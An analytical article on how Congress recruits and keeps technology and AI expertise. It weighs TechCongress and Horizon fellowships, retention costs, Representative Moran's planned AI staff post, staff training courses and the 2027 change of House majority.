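Defenders reply first that fellowships reach people whom Congress could not otherwise recruit. An engineer with no political experience would rarely think of applying to be a legislative assistant, and few offices would hire one based on a résumé alone. Many of the TechCongress fellows Shorr interviewed knew little about policy when they arrived. The Wyden aide called outside fellowships an "essential pathway" for recruiting and training mid-career staff and specialists. A fellowship in effect gives the office a year to try out the fellow before deciding whether to hire them.

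The hiring record supports this up to a point. Around 30 technologists have joined congressional staff through TechCongress, and most would probably not have applied without it. Shorr found that two fellows from the first two classes had become permanent staff by 2018: Sunmin Kim with Senator Brian Schatz and Chris Soghoian with Wyden. In his 2026 interview with Transformer, Kosar especially welcomed fellowships that persuade technically skilled people to stay in government.

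The second reply is that money, not the fellowship's design, stops offices from keeping fellows. The best evidence is the gap Moore describes between how many fellows want to stay and how many can, and it suggests a cheap remedy. In a class of 15, about ten would like to stay and five do. If Congress hired the other five each year and they stayed for three years, it would need 15 extra posts. Those posts would cost about $1.8 million a year in salaries at the $120,715 that a House legislative director earned in 2024. The technology companies with the largest lobbying budgets spend several times that.

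Congress sets its own budget and could afford $1.8 million. Individual offices do have limited money, but many choose to spend it on a press aide or a caseworker rather than a technologist. Limited budgets explain why a particular legislative director cannot keep a particular fellow, but Kosar's account of members who are afraid to spend more on themselves is a more convincing explanation of why Congress as a whole has not fixed the problem.

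Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation takes a position between the two. He told Bordelon that relying on fellows is "suboptimal", particularly when companies pay for them, but that they are a valuable stopgap for committees that have lost their expertise. Moore would probably agree with much of this. He told Roll Call in 2026 that technical expertise "needs to live in-house", and TechCongress was originally intended in part to show offices the value of such expertise so that they would hire experts themselves. The main disagreement is over whether fellowships lead to permanent posts or make them seem less urgent.

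A fellow who leaves Congress may still be useful to it. *As the Congressional Science Fellowship Turns 50, Former Fellows Reflect* (Johnson, 2023) profiles three former congressional fellows of the American Physical Society. One worked at the Department of Energy, another at the National Science Foundation, and the third had her own consulting business. All three understood how Congress works, and an aide could call any of them for advice. But none of them worked for Congress, and a former fellow's advice can reflect a new employer's interests. Congress turned to fellows partly to avoid depending on outsiders with such interests.

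### What offices do when a fellow leaves

Offices that have had a fellow would start paying for specialists if TechCongress's theory is right, or ask for another fellow if Kosar's worry is right. Nobody has systematically studied what these offices do, but TechCongress's lists for 2025 and 2026 provide a few cases.

| Host in 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|
| House Foreign Affairs Committee | Hired its fellow, Rahul Hebbar, and also took a new fellow |
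| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee | Hired its fellow, Ilona Bodnar, as a technical policy adviser |
| Senator Lummis | Hired a different 2025 fellow, Connor Sandagata, to work on AI and other subjects |
| Senator Mike Rounds | Took a new fellow |
| House Select Committee on China | Took a new fellow |

The first three cases support TechCongress. In 2025, TechCongress placed Matt Burtell in Lummis's office to work on AI and competition policy. The office then hired someone else from the same class, apparently because it wanted a permanent aide with those skills and Burtell was unavailable or less suited to the job. That is close to what TechCongress hoped would happen, though only the office knows whether hosting Burtell led to the hire.

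Rounds's office seems closer to what Kosar feared. It had fellows from Horizon and AAAS in 2023, and from TechCongress in 2025 and 2026. But it may also have hired permanent technology staff, possibly including Joel Burke, the former TechCongress fellow who advised the office on AI legislation.

The Foreign Affairs Committee did both, which suggests that the two theories are compatible. An office that takes technology seriously may hire one specialist and still want a second for free. To find out which effect is larger, a researcher would have to use several years of House and Senate payroll records to check whether offices that have hosted fellows spend more on technical staff than similar offices. Both chambers publish these records, so the work would take time but no special access.

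### Representative Moran's AI post

Representative Nathaniel Moran is instead recruiting an AI specialist to his own staff for 2027. Irwin reported that the specialist would be in addition to the legislative aide who already handles AI, and that other members are expected to create similar posts. Moran wants someone with a background in AI, policy research or national security.

Irwin does not state how much the post will pay or which budget will fund it. She describes the fellow as personal staff whom Moran employs directly, which suggests that the money will come from his House allowance. In that case, the fellow is an ordinary employee despite the title and takes up one of the office's limited positions. If an outside organization paid, the fellow would have to belong to an established educational program, and Moran could not raise the money for it. He should know this rule because he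 sits on the House Ethics Committee.

A post like this is particularly useful to a member in Moran's position. He is on the Ways and Means Committee, the Ethics Committee and the Select Committee on China, which has technology specialists but cannot amend bills. He has no seat on the committees that handle most major AI legislation, so he can't rely on their staff for briefings. With his own specialist, he can write AI bills from outside those committees, as he already did in 2026.

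If the person stays for the whole two-year Congress, they will have about twice as long as a typical fellow and can work on a bill from drafting to a vote. But the knowledge still depends on one member, because the post will probably disappear if Moran loses his seat or is no longer interested in AI. Schakowsky's and Lummis's aides are about to lose their posts in a similar way.

### Courses for existing staff

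Congress can also train its existing staff. Besides its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, the Foundation for American Innovation co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI holds an annual boot camp for congressional staff, according to Transformer.

The McCourt School of Public Policy's *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship* describes a six-week course at Georgetown University. In spring 2026 the course met on Fridays from 4:30 to 7 pm, for about 15 hours in total. Its case studies show how technology can make a law succeed or fail once an agency carries it out. Participants come from both parties and both chambers, and include committee staff and aides in members' offices.

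One clear advantage of these courses over fellowships is that the participants already have jobs in Congress, so nobody has to find them a vacancy or a salary afterwards. Fifteen hours may teach a lawyer to ask about a computing threshold, but will not teach her to judge whether it is set at the right level. Transformer describes the aim of such programs as enough literacy to know which questions to ask and which answers to distrust.

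Courses are also a poor substitute for a specialist when an office has to write the technical parts of a bill. They can raise the same concerns about influence as fellowships. An aide who learns about frontier AI mainly by visiting the companies that build it may adopt those companies' view of what regulation would cost. Courses with no industry involvement avoid this problem, but their funders could still influence what they teach.

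### What each route costs

| Route | Yearly cost per person | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| TechCongress mid-career fellow (2026) | $96,720, plus up to about $11,600 in allowances | Sponsor |
| Horizon fellow (2027) | $130,000, plus up to $23,000 in allowances | Sponsor |
| House legislative assistant (2024) | $78,605, before benefits | House |
| House legislative director (2024) | $120,715, before benefits | House |
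| Moran's AI fellow (2027) | Not announced | Apparently the House |
| Georgetown course (2026) | About $570 of a legislative assistant's time | Not stated |

The fellowship figures leave out what sponsors spend on recruitment, training and their own staff, so the full cost of a fellow is higher. The figure for the Georgetown course covers only 15 hours of the aide's time at the average House salary. It leaves out the cost of teaching, and it may overstate the cost to the office because much of each session falls after normal working hours.

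A fellow costs at least as much as a typical legislative assistant, so fellowships shift the cost of expertise from taxpayers to donors rather than reducing it. The sponsor's long-term return depends on how many fellows Congress keeps and for how long. If a third stay for three years, each fellowship leads to an average of one more year of work, paid for by Congress, compared with six months if only a quarter stay for two years.

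Permanent specialists in every office would cost more, but not an extraordinary amount. One for each of the 535 members would cost about $42 million a year at a legislative assistant's salary, or $65 million at a legislative director's. That is less than the roughly $100 million Graves estimates for a new Office of Technology Assessment. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties have proposed yet another bill to revive that office. A central office can study a subject in depth for all members, while a personal aide can tell one member how to vote on an amendment that afternoon.

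The House salaries in the table may be too low to attract AI specialists. A Horizon fellow who joins the House as a legislative assistant could take a 40% pay cut. One former fellow told Shorr that they would like to return to public service despite a large pay cut, but Congress can't count on many people to feel the same. An office that wants to keep its fellow may need to offer a senior title as well as a vacancy.

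### The change of majority in January 2027

House committee specialists face more immediate uncertainty, because the majority party hires most committee staff and Democrats are due to take power in January. Suppose a committee has 40 majority staff and 20 minority staff. When control changes, Republicans have to cut 20 positions and Democrats can fill 20, so up to a third of the committee's staff may be new.

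A former fellow on the Republican staff of such a committee could lose their job through no fault of their own. Hebbar may be at some risk, since the Foreign Affairs Committee's majority staff appears to have hired him. A Republican senator or representative could hire a displaced specialist, which would keep the expertise in Congress. A change in the House does not affect Senate committees or members' personal offices, except where members have lost or retired.

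The timing is unusually good for fellows working for Democrats, because TechCongress's mid-career fellows finish in December, just as Democrats are filling committee positions. TechCongress's 2027 class will arrive in January and look for host offices in the following weeks. Republican committee staff will then have fewer paid positions and more reason to want a fellow, since fellows do not count towards the committee's staff ceiling.

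The change could also give a former fellow one of the most senior staff jobs in the House. Ana Unruh Cohen, who was a House fellow through AAAS in 2001–02, returned to the Natural Resources Committee in 2025 as its Democratic staff director, according to AAAS (2025). If she is still there and Representative Jared Huffman becomes chair, she would normally lead the majority staff, 25 years after her fellowship.
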